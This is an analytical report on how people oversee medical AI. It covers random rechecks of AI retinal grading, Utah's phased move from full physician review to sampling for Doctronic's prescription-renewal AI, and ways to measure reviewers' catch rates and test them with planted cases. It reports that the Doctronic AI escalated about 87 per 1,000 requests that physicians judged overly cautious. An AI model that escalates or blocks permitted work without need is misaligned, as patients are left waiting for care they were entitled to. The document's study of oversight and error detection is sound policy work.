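Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight programs did at least as well as the first human graders on pre-proliferative and proliferative disease. That conclusion depends on how the graders' successes are counted. The graders marked 95.4% of pre-proliferative and 95.8% of proliferative cases as referable, but recorded some retinopathy in 99.4% and 98.4%. Any sign of retinopathy sends an image to a second grader, so the higher figures are the fairer comparison with software that flags any disease. By that measure,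 NEC and EyeArt still match or beat the graders, while OphtAI and MONA do worse. Both comparisons favour the graders, because the final human grade was treated as correct.

EyeArt would have missed about 440 of the 24,479 referable cases, including about 12 with proliferative disease. Rechecking 10% of the visits it cleared would mean regrading about 10,400, including about 44 of the missed referable cases but probably only one with proliferative disease. That would be enough for a reasonable estimate of the overall miss rate, but one proliferative case in two years, at one of the country's largest programmes, would be too few to learn much about the most serious errors.

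Few of the missed cases were urgent. Among 18,887 referable cases with good vision, each program missed between five and 24 that were urgently referred to hospital. Regular screening provides another chance to catch slower-moving disease, although England now invites low-risk patients only every two years.

Replacing first graders with EyeArt would also change second graders' work. If final grades are a fair guide to what first graders send on, second graders in North East London currently see about 41% of visits. With EyeArt they would see about 54%, including many healthy eyes that the software wrongly flagged. Macdonald and colleagues warn that knowing the software's decision could influence graders, so hiding it might help. But second graders would still know that they were seeing most images because the software had flagged them.

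The committee's review found no study that compared the final grades from this full arrangement with those from human first grading. It recommends a trial within the NHS, using only programs with high sensitivity for serious disease and no sign of bias by age or ethnicity. The share of cleared images that people recheck could rise above 10%, at least at first. The UK National Screening Committee does not currently recommend automated grading, and it invited comments on the new evidence until 3 August 2026 (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

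A larger recheck is sensible for new software. England already rechecks more of the work of trainees and of graders who fall below its standard, as Macdonald and colleagues note. Rechecking half of EyeArt's negatives instead of 10% would include about six of the 12 missed proliferative cases and require about 41,500 more gradings over two years.

### American devices that give the result alone

Some American clinics use software that gives patients a result without a person grading the images. The first such device, IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), was authorised in 2018. Staff take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. The specialist will catch most false alarms, but nobody looks at the images of patients the software clears.

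In the trial that led to authorisation, IDx-DR flagged 87% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 91% of the others. The British evidence review cites two later studies, from the United States and Germany, in which IDx-DR's sensitivity for referable disease was at least similar to that of human graders but its specificity was lower. The lower specificity is tolerable because a specialist examines patients who test positive.

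There is much less evidence from routine use. The British review's before-and-after studies, from the United States and Spain, measured how many people had their eyes tested, how many received referrals and how many attended follow-up. None measured whether fewer people lost their sight. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* cautions that regulatory clearance doesn't guarantee a device is ready for real-world use.

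The United States has no national diabetic eye screening programme that could require a 10% recheck, and the smear rule applies only to laboratories. A clinic that doesn't organise its own recheck will learn of a missed case only at the patient's next test or when the patient notices a change in vision. A small clinic might clear 800 patients in a year, and 10% of them could include one missed case or none, so small clinics would need to pool their rechecks, as hospitals would for chest X-rays.

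### Scattered lapses and repeated errors

The smear and eye programmes designed their rechecks for large groups of people, each of whom makes somewhat different mistakes. North East London has 40 graders. If one is tired and overlooks a haemorrhage, another may well notice a similar one the next day. But software that can't detect a certain kind of haemorrhage will miss it in every patient, at every site that uses the software.

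Suppose a program clears 100,000 patients a year and always misses a rare pattern of damage that 20 of them have. A random 10% sample would include about two of these patients, with a 12% chance of including none. Two errors among 10,000 rechecked patients might be an excellent result if tired human graders had made them, but here they are the only sign of a fault that will affect 20 patients every year until someone corrects it.

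Once someone has recognised the pattern in repeated errors, the service can search its stored images for the other 18 patients, and the manufacturer can correct the fault everywhere. Finding two unrelated human lapses does not help the service locate the others. Macdonald and colleagues therefore recommend examining the types of errors that software makes as well as counting them.

Human graders share weaknesses too, so the contrast with software is not absolute. The London graders missed more proliferative disease in older patients, whose cataracts and small pupils make images harder to read. But the gap between age groups can be larger with software. MONA flagged 90.2% of referable cases in patients under 30 but only 76.2% in those aged 75 or over, while EyeArt flagged 99.2% and 97.5%.

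New York's smear rule requires rechecking 10% of each screener's smears because a laboratory-wide average could hide one poor performer. When a single AI program makes every first decision, the equivalent is to sample separately by age, ethnicity, camera and screening centre, with extra rechecks for small groups. Sampling would also have to restart after each major software update.

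## Utah's plan to move from full review to random checks

Utah plans to reduce human review of an AI that renews prescriptions, made by the company Doctronic, in three stages. At first, the company's physicians approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Next, they check renewals soon after the AI has issued them. Eventually they would review only a sample, much as the smear and eye programmes do with normal results.

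State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for one company's product for a limited period, but according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency regulating the industry has to agree. The office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed such an agreement in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026.

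### How the AI handles a request

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* describes the procedure. Although the title calls it a draft, all three parties signed it. A patient proves their identity online and photographs a pill bottle or an old prescription label. Doctronic checks the details against Surescripts, a national prescription database. A chatbot then asks what the medicine is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests that were due.

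If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the request to a physician, which the agreement calls escalation. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal and can also refer it to a physician.

The original list had 192 drugs, including vitamins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It can still do harm by renewing a drug that has become dangerous for the patient or by delaying one that the patient needs.

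### Three phases without a pass mark

The agreement sets out the phases as follows.

| Phase | Cases covered | When physicians review | Share reviewed | Measures added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Before the prescription reaches the pharmacy | All | AI approval rate, agreement with physicians, successful transmission |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Afterwards | All | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
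| Three | Everyone after that | Monthly | 5–10% of renewals | Patient satisfaction, time taken |

In phase three, Doctronic also has to analyse escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year.

The order of the phases is sensible. In phase one, a physician can stop a wrong renewal before the patient receives it. In phase two, a physician who reviews the renewal quickly can still phone the patient after a few doses, but the agreement sets no deadline for review. In phase three, a patient could finish a 30-day supply before the monthly review, and at least nine in ten renewals would not be reviewed.

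The agreement names the measures but sets no numerical thresholds that Doctronic must meet to advance to the next phase. In April 2026 the state added that the AI must show "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two can start, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). This requirement has no numerical threshold either, so the office will have to decide what level of agreement is good enough after seeing the results.

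Published accounts also differ on how many cases each phase covers. The agreement specifies the first 250 patients, while Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) report 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. A Department of Commerce spokesperson also gave MedPage Today the per-class figure, in an article reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), so the state may now run the pilot that way.

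The agreement's drug list has nine classes, so requiring 250 reviews for each class would mean 2,250 reviews instead of 250. If 250 reviews were spread evenly, each class would get about 28, and 28 reviews without an error can't rule out an error rate of about 10% in that class. Blood thinners might get fewer, because their class is one of the smallest, with five drugs.

The agreement requires review of every decision in phase two. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two and sample at random in phase three. If that is right, physicians would check about 100 of the 1,000 patients, and most patients would lose a prompt second look one phase earlier than the agreement provides. The signed agreement is the more reliable source unless the state has amended it.

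### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The next table shows these results per 1,000 requests.

| Per 1,000 requests | Number |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, second approved the renewal | 43 |
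| Neither physician approved without more information | 22 |
| AI escalated the request | 280 |
| Physician agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| Physician called the escalation overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. In the other 9%, the physician wanted something more, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician reviewed these cases and usually agreed with the AI, so 97% of the recommendations were approved by at least one physician.

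Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there had been 250 requests and 180 were recommended for renewal, the 95% confidence interval for the 91% agreement rate would run from about 86% to 94%. An agreement rate without a case count can't support a decision to end full review.

The results are less impressive than the 99.2% Doctronic cited in its application, which was how often the AI's treatment plans matched the clinicians' in a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still safe. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.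 Doctronic could have provided some by running the AI on old renewal requests and comparing its answers with physicians' decisions, as Scotland did with old eye photographs.

### Why 97% is too generous

Rechecking the disputed cases alone could raise the agreement rate but not lower it, as in the FDA's example of rechecked test results. Nobody is reported to have rechecked the renewals that the first physician approved, which made up 655 of every 1,000 requests.

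Suppose second physicians had reviewed all 720 recommendations and queried 9% of them, or 65, as the first physicians did. They queried 22 of the cases the first physicians had queried, so the other 43 queries would have been on renewals the first physicians had approved. Requiring both physicians' approval would then give the AI a score of 85% (612 of 720), compared with 97% if one approval is enough.

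In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its Medical Licensing Board, the office reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is plausible because, on the assumption above, two physicians would agree with each other in 88% of cases, close to their 91% agreement with the AI. But measuring agreement between physicians properly requires second opinions on renewals that the first physician approved, and the published description mentions second opinions only for disputed renewals.

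The first physicians' approvals are also weaker evidence than they look, because these physicians work for Doctronic, which wants to reach the later phases. The agreement also doesn't require them to record their own decision before seeing the AI's, a step that would have limited automation bias. In the Baltimore–Washington simulation of patient messages, physicians caught only about a third of the wrong drafts. Utah's reviewers may do better because renewals come with a more structured history, but nobody has published their catch rate.

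### What the reviewers could not see

Doctronic's physicians mostly judge the AI's recommendation from the information the AI has gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) describes what this information can leave out. A full medical record might show failing kidneys, low blood pressure, a recent pregnancy or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for someone taking an antidepressant. It might also show that a hospital has stopped the drug, even though the old prescription still looks active in Surescripts.

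A patient who misunderstood the hospital's instructions might ask to renew that drug. If the patient doesn't mention the hospital stay, the AI may recommend the renewal, and the physician, who doesn't know about the stay either, may approve it. The state's data would count this as agreement. The 91% therefore mainly measures how often the AI agrees with a physician who has the same facts, and it doesn't measure how often important facts were missing.

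Physicians who asked for laboratory results may have been responding to this problem. If a second physician approved the renewal on the information already gathered, that does not show the first was wrong to ask.

The office argues that ordinary renewals often rest on little information too. Covering clinicians work through queues of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber. Ordinary practice is a fair comparison for judging whether the pilot makes patients worse off. But the office concedes that long-term records matter most for chronic illness, which Doctronic's patients have. The pilot also plans no comparison group, so it can't show whether the AI makes more or fewer harmful renewals than an ordinary clinic.

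The office considered requiring access to patients' records but instead recommended that Doctronic ask patients on their first or second visit to share their records or have a free video appointment. Doctronic would note the reason if they declined. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude many of the people the service is meant to help.

The milder rule could also make the audit much more informative. Independent physicians could reassess a random sample of approved renewals from patients who shared their records, using the full record and without seeing the AI's decision. The result might not apply to patients who declined, but it would give a first estimate of how many errors the AI and the reviewers share.

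### How much a clean record would prove

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. These results are reassuring about phase one, but they are weaker evidence of how the AI would perform alone, because a physician had approved every renewal before a patient could receive it.

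If the reviewers find no serious errors, the rule of three gives the highest error rate that this result can't rule out.

| Reviews with no serious error found | Limit if reviewers catch every error | Limit if they catch a third |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase one, counted by patient) | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 350 (phase one plus 10% of phase two) | 0.86% | 2.6% |
| 1,250 (phases one and two, all reviewed) | 0.24% | 0.72% |
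| 2,250 (phase one, counted in each of nine classes) | 0.13% | 0.40% |

For a service that renews 10,000 prescriptions a year, a limit of 1.2% would mean up to 120 serious errors, and 0.24% would mean up to 24.

The upper limits on the rate of wrong renewals are higher still, because the AI recommended renewal in only 72% of cases. Among 250 requests, reviewers would see about 180 recommended renewals. Even if the reviewers were perfect and found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 1.7%. Returning patients also add less information than new patients would, and Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use is very high.

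Phase two would improve the estimate considerably if physicians review every case. If the state instead moved directly from 250 reviews without errors to a 10% sample, it would rely on that sample to find problems that phase one was too small to reveal.

The sample is not well suited to detecting a rise in the error rate. If the AI renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and made a serious error in 0.2% of them, it would make 24 serious errors a year, and a 10% sample would include two or three of them on average. If reviewers made no mistakes and false alarms were limited to 5% of years, a 10% sample would have about a 35% chance of detecting a doubling of the error rate within a year. A 5% sample would have about a 22% chance.

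The agreement doesn't guarantee extra reviews of the riskier drugs either. It calls for a "structured sampling approach" but sets no minimum for any class of drug.

### Making the AI less cautious

Physicians called 87 escalations per 1,000 requests overly cautious, and each of those patients had to wait for a physician or try elsewhere. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. The state says it isn't in a hurry to reduce overcaution.

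If the AI started to approve all 87, they would make up about 11% of its renewals. They would also be unusual cases, since something about each one led the AI to escalate it. The earlier agreement rate doesn't measure how often the retuned AI would be wrong on cases like these that no physician reviewed. The state could require new full reviews after each such change, at least for the kinds of request the AI used to escalate.

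Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, has warned about a wider version of this problem, which she calls scope creep. After an organisation accepts a system, the vendor may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it first received. Doctronic already hopes to add more drugs, including some injectable ones.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

In a letter dated 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They also argued that each renewal needs a clinical reassessment, because the dose may need changing, a new drug may interact with the old one, or the treatment may no longer work. Patients who keep renewing without a reassessment could stay on an unsuitable drug for years.

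The state refused the next day. It argued mainly that a licensed physician reviewed every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. It also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and it invited the board to join it in examining the agreement rates.

That reply answers the objection for phase one, if the reviews are careful, but not for phase three, when most renewals would have no physician's reassessment. The disagreement is over whether the chatbot's questions can replace that reassessment for a stable patient. The agreement rate can't settle this, because the physicians also relied on the chatbot's questions.

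Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the board, gave The Philadelphia Inquirer the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The office addressed several such concerns in its May memo. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. For three blood thinners, it proposed asking about bleeding before every refill, limiting the first renewal to 30 days, and adding a physician visit at about day 90 and a physician review twice a year after that. It also proposed limits on steroids, and blood tests for people taking the diuretic chlorthalidone.

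These visits are a better safeguard for risky drugs than a 5–10% sample, since every patient taking those drugs would see a physician. They also weaken one of the office's arguments. The office had justified the milder rule on medical records partly by saying that the list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet in the same memo it asked for laboratory results for some drugs still on the list.

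In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, sided with the board. It argued in a letter to Smith that agreement rates alone don't establish safety and that reviewers may trust the AI too much. It opposed any move to autonomous renewal without independent evidence on missed problems, medication errors, and whether some groups of patients fare worse.

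### Mello's criticisms and the independent review

In a March 2026 analysis in JAMA Health Forum, Mello found little evidence on the AI's performance before launch, no plan for independent evaluation and no plan to publish Doctronic's own findings, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). She also pointed out that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. An audit of renewals would miss the harm from lost check-ups, because a renewal could be correct while the patient's untreated high blood pressure went unnoticed for another year.

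The state has since dealt with part of this by publishing the five-month data and starting an independent evaluation. Its slides list Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group and mention "third-party validation of reported data". Confirming Doctronic's counts would show only that the 91% was calculated correctly. To show that the approved renewals were safe, the evaluators would also need to re-examine a sample of them.

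Mello was also concerned about responsibility for harm, and told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not yet worked out whether a company like Doctronic bears the same responsibility as a prescribing physician. Under the agreement, patients keep their legal remedies, but the licensing division won't discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its May memo, the office proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

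### The pilot in late 2026

In July 2026, Doctronic's physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and the company expected to move to full automation soon. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one about seven months after it began.

Progress has been slow, possibly because fewer than 250 patients have used the service, because the state is counting 250 prescriptions in each class, or because it decided that the evidence was not yet good enough. The third explanation would be the most encouraging sign of oversight, but the published results don't show which is correct.

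The agreement lasts 12 months from signing and can be extended once by up to 12 more. Without an extension, it would end in late October 2026, possibly before the AI has issued any renewals without a physician's prior approval. In that case, the pilot would have tested only physicians working with an AI, and the state would have no direct evidence about random checks.

### Legion's stricter test

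Utah has meanwhile approved more pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Legion, Nolla and August alongside Doctronic, and reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. The office has about 40 new proposals to consider. A network of clinicians now helps review proposals and develop standards of evidence, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Clinical AI Advisory Network*.

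Legion Health is a psychiatry clinic whose AI renews drugs such as common antidepressants for stable patients. The Utah Department of Commerce states in *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care* that the AI must pass a request to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. The phases resemble Doctronic's but have required agreement rates. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. After these two phases, review moves to monthly random sampling.

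Legion can therefore have at most four disagreements in the first phase and nine in the second. With 91% agreement, Doctronic's AI would have about 22 disagreements in 250 cases, far too many to pass. Even its 97% would not be enough. Legion's narrower range of drugs should make agreement easier, though. It is unclear from the state's summary whether a request for more information counts as a disagreement.

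Having two phases makes the test much harder to pass by luck. If physicians would dispute 1.5% of the AI's decisions in the long run, the AI would have about a 68% chance of passing the first phase but only about a 7% chance of passing the second. If they would dispute 0.5%, it would usually pass both.

A fixed pass mark improves on Doctronic's agreement because people would notice if the state lowered its standard after seeing the results. But careless approvals would raise the agreement rate, and if Legion employs the reviewers, they will know that a fifth disagreement in the first phase means failure. Four trivial disagreements also count the same as four dangerous ones, so the state would need to check how serious each one was, as it has done with Doctronic's disagreements.

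## Measuring reviewers, and what rules ask of them

Legion's pass marks are agreement rates, which a service can read from its logs, along with overrides and the time spent on each case. Three other measures are more closely tied to safety but harder to collect: the share of AI errors that reviewers catch, the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change, and what later happens to the patients.

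### Agreement and override rates

Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no answers in 10,000 cases and gets 200 (2%) wrong. The table compares four hypothetical reviewers who each check every answer.

| Reviewer | Agreement rate | Override rate | AI errors caught | Correct answers wrongly changed | Wrong results afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Perfect | 98% | 2% | 200 | 0 | 0 |
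| Selective | 97.6% | 2.4% | 140 | 98 | 158 |
| Objects at random | 97.6% | 2.4% | 5 | 233 | 428 |

A reviewer who accepts every AI output has the highest possible agreement rate but catches no errors. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer who agrees with it in more than 98% has missed at least one error.

The last two reviewers override equally often, yet one removes most of the AI's errors and the other more than doubles the number of wrong results. A second clinician could tell them apart by judging each reviewer's 238 overridden cases without knowing which answer was the AI's. The selective reviewer was right in 59% of them and the random one in about 2%. This check takes little work, but it misses the 60 errors that the selective reviewer accepted, which are scattered among the 9,762 unchanged answers.

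*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists edits, overrides, explicit ratings and later clinical actions among the evidence a service can collect when staff review AI outputs. Edits to text are hard to interpret, since some physicians in Biro's simulation edited a draft but left its error in. Asking reviewers to give a reason for each change would help distinguish edits that protect the patient, such as a corrected dose, from those that don't, such as a friendlier greeting.

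### Time per case

Very short review times can show that a reviewer didn't read the material. A physician who approves a two-page summary in four seconds, for example, can't have read it. Longer times are weaker evidence that the reviewer did read it, because the recorded time can include interruptions such as phone calls.

Average review times can also mislead. A reviewer who spends 10 seconds on each of 90 cases and eight and a half minutes on each of the other 10 averages one minute, the same as a colleague who spends a minute on every case. The first reviewer may be sensibly concentrating on the difficult cases or skimming everything the AI calls normal. Radiologists in the German PRAIM study spent about half as long on images tagged normal, but it was impossible to tell from the times alone whether they missed more cancers there.

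A service would do better to look into the shortest reviews than to reward long ones, because staff who know that managers want longer reviews can simply leave cases open on the screen.

### Errors caught and errors introduced

The catch rate is the most direct measure of what a reviewer contributes, but a single percentage can mix trivial errors with dangerous ones. A reviewer who caught 90 misspellings and missed 10 overdoses would score 90%. Services should therefore report a separate rate for errors that could cause serious harm.

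Reviewers can also turn correct outputs into wrong ones. In Google's study of its chatbot AMIE, the overseeing physicians' edits worsened the diagnoses more often than they improved them. The selective reviewer in the table removed 140 errors but introduced 98. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors reduces total errors only if they wrongly change fewer than 1.4% of the correct outputs. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.2%, that limit would fall to 0.14%, or about one correct output in 700. A service may accept more wrong changes than this if each one leads only to an extra test.

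*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, a person recognises a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, a person intervenes on wrong outputs and trusts right ones well enough that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. A catch rate measures error detection. To judge synergy, a service also needs to know how often reviewers make wrong changes, and how accurate the AI and the clinicians are when each works alone.

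### Later outcomes

Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so the final test is patient outcomes. Incident reports are a poor measure of that harm. In *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, the law professor Nicholson Price writes that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed. Even when an injury is obviously linked to the AI, the FDA may not receive a report, and routine reporting doesn't cover problems such as worse performance in one group of patients.

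Outcomes are also too sparse to judge individual reviewers. A reviewer who checks 5,000 outputs a year, the minimum caseload for an English mammogram reader, would see about ten errors at an error rate of 0.2%. The difference between catching four of them one year and seven the next could easily be chance. A service can learn more by pooling outcomes to compare two ways of organising the review.

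A low catch rate isn't necessarily the reviewer's fault. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, AI looks for bleeding on head scans. Front-line radiologists correct individual results, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and clinical safety officers watch for a decline in the AI's performance. If all the front-line radiologists miss the same kind of error, the senior radiologist may need to change the display or allow more time.

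### Separating skill from readiness to object

A reviewer may miss an error because it looks just like a correct output, or because the reviewer notices something odd but hesitates to object. Signal detection theory measures these two causes separately. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study human oversight. The suspicion scores used earlier to explain the prevalence effect are an example of the theory.

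*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines detection sensitivity, written d′, which here amounts to the distance, in standard deviations, between the average suspicion scores of wrong and correct outputs. This differs from the sensitivity of a screening test. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The other quantity, the criterion c, describes how much suspicion the reviewer needs before objecting.

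A service can calculate both from the catch rate, H, and the share of correct outputs wrongly changed, F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Suppose one reviewer catches 69% of errors and changes 6.7% of correct outputs, while another catches 31% and changes 0.6%. Both have a d′ of 2, since 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2 and −0.5 − (−2.5) = 2. Their criteria are 0.5 and 1.5. The second reviewer is just as good at recognising errors but much less willing to object, so more practice at spotting errors may not help.

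The selective reviewer in the table has a d′ of about 2.9 and the random one has 0, although their override rates are identical. For the reviewer who accepts everything, d′ is undefined, and the record doesn't show whether that person could recognise an error if they looked.

The best criterion depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. To minimise expected harm, a reviewer should object when the output's level of suspicion is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, where:

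β = (correct outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (harm of a wrong change ÷ harm of a missed error)

With an AI error rate of 2%, the first ratio is 49. The next table gives the best possible results for a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who checks 10,000 outputs.

| Harm of a missed error, compared with a wrong change | Errors caught, of 200 | Correct outputs wrongly changed, of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 34 (17%) | 16 (0.2%) |
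| 10 times as great | 116 (58%) | 356 (3.6%) |
| 49 times as great | 168 (84%) | 1,555 (16%) |

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, this reviewer could do no better overall, so a catch rate of 17% does not by itself show negligence. Managers should therefore decide how to weigh the two mistakes, and tell the reviewers, before setting a target catch rate.

The way an AI presents its output can also move the criterion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that measures of accuracy and agreement don't reveal such shifts. It reports that people kept roughly the same criterion as without AI when the system was "hypothesis-driven", meaning it helped them weigh possible answers instead of recommending one.

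Langer and colleagues extend the theory to unfair outputs, which requires someone to choose a standard of fairness first. Reviewers who see one case at a time also have trouble detecting unfairness, because a pattern such as the software missing more disease in older patients shows up only in totals across many patients.

### Planting test cases in routine work

Real bombs and guns rarely turn up in luggage, so many airports already test security officers during routine work with threat image projection. The system inserts stored X-ray images of weapons into the images of passengers' bags and records whether the officer notices.

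*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that showing officers fake threats makes threats more common and gives officers feedback they would otherwise almost never receive. At the European airport studied, officers found 88% of the fake threats on average. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who score below a minimum must have remedial training and pass a test before screening bags again.

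The score counts only the threats found, so an officer who flagged every bag would get 100%. It also depends on the fakes looking real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of the images. About 34% showed a weapon in an impossible position or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. If officers learn to look for these flaws, the score will partly measure their skill at spotting fakes.

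A medical service could avoid artificial-looking cases by reusing real AI errors from its archive, with the patients' identities removed. These would still be unrepresentative, because they include only errors that someone eventually found. The service could also calculate how often reviewers miss each planted error, as the airport study did for each fake threat over a year. Knowing how hard each error is would keep reviewers from scoring low merely because they were given the difficult ones.

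It is hard to show that a good score on fake bombs predicts success with real ones, because there are too few real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues studied how realistic the images looked, which is only part of that question. Medicine could provide a better test. Suppose a large service had 40 reviewers who each saw ten real errors a year. If it split them into a high-scoring and a low-scoring half, each half would see 200 real errors a year. If scores on planted cases predict performance on real errors, follow-up should show that the high-scoring half caught clearly more of them. Until a service has run this test, its scores are better suited to finding weak points in training than to ranking staff.

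Estimating one reviewer's catch rate reasonably well also requires many planted errors. If a reviewer caught 30 of 50, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 72%. With 120 of 200, it would run from 53% to 67%. Planting 50 errors among 5,000 real outputs would raise the overall share of wrong outputs from 0.2% to about 1.2%. That might make reviewers more alert to real errors, but the measured catch rate would then apply only while the planting continued.

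Patient safety is the most serious objection to planted cases. Even if these involve only fictional or archived patients, as in the experiments, the software must stop every planted result before it reaches a letter, a pharmacy or a medical record. The service would also have to test that safeguard regularly and make sure the extra work doesn't delay urgent cases. Where this is too difficult, reviewers could take a separate test, although they would know they were being tested.

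Reviewers may also try to improve their scores without reviewing better. If managers judge them on catch rate alone, they can raise it by objecting more often. They can also warn one another about planted cases they recognise. Measuring both H and F removes the benefit of objecting indiscriminately, and replacing the planted cases regularly makes the warnings less useful.

Secret testing would probably damage trust if staff discovered it. A service can instead tell reviewers in advance that some cases are tests, who will see the scores and what the consequences could be, without revealing which cases are the tests. Immediate private feedback on each test case would help reviewers learn, and Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that feedback improves motivation. If staff can lose their jobs over one bad month, they have more reason to game the system, so sanctions should depend on more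 evidence.

### What European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act treats many medical AI systems as high-risk. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its outputs correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. *The EU AI Act*, a guidance paper for healthcare facilities, adds that hospitals must appoint qualified staff to supervise each high-risk system. These staff need the authority and technical means to adapt the system or switch it off.

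Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* notes that the EU's separate regulation on medical devices has no specific requirement for human oversight. The regulation calls for safety mechanisms that might imply an override button, but it doesn't define anyone's duty to use one.

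Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum catch rate, so the EU has a firmer rule for measuring luggage screeners than for measuring reviewers of medical AI. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, say it remains unclear when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

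They describe two ways to check compliance. An inspector could use a checklist, with items such as whether staff have learned about their tendency to trust AI too much and whether the system has a stop button. Or researchers could watch staff oversee the system for a set period and measure whether they detect and correct its errors. Checklists are cheap, but oversight that doesn't work can still pass them.

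Testing provides real evidence, but it needs specialists in experimental methods, and a result from one hospital may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often a hospital would have to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist and adding a test where the checklist leaves doubt. That is a sensible compromise for low-risk tools, but a checklist should never be enough where the reviewer is the main protection against serious harm.

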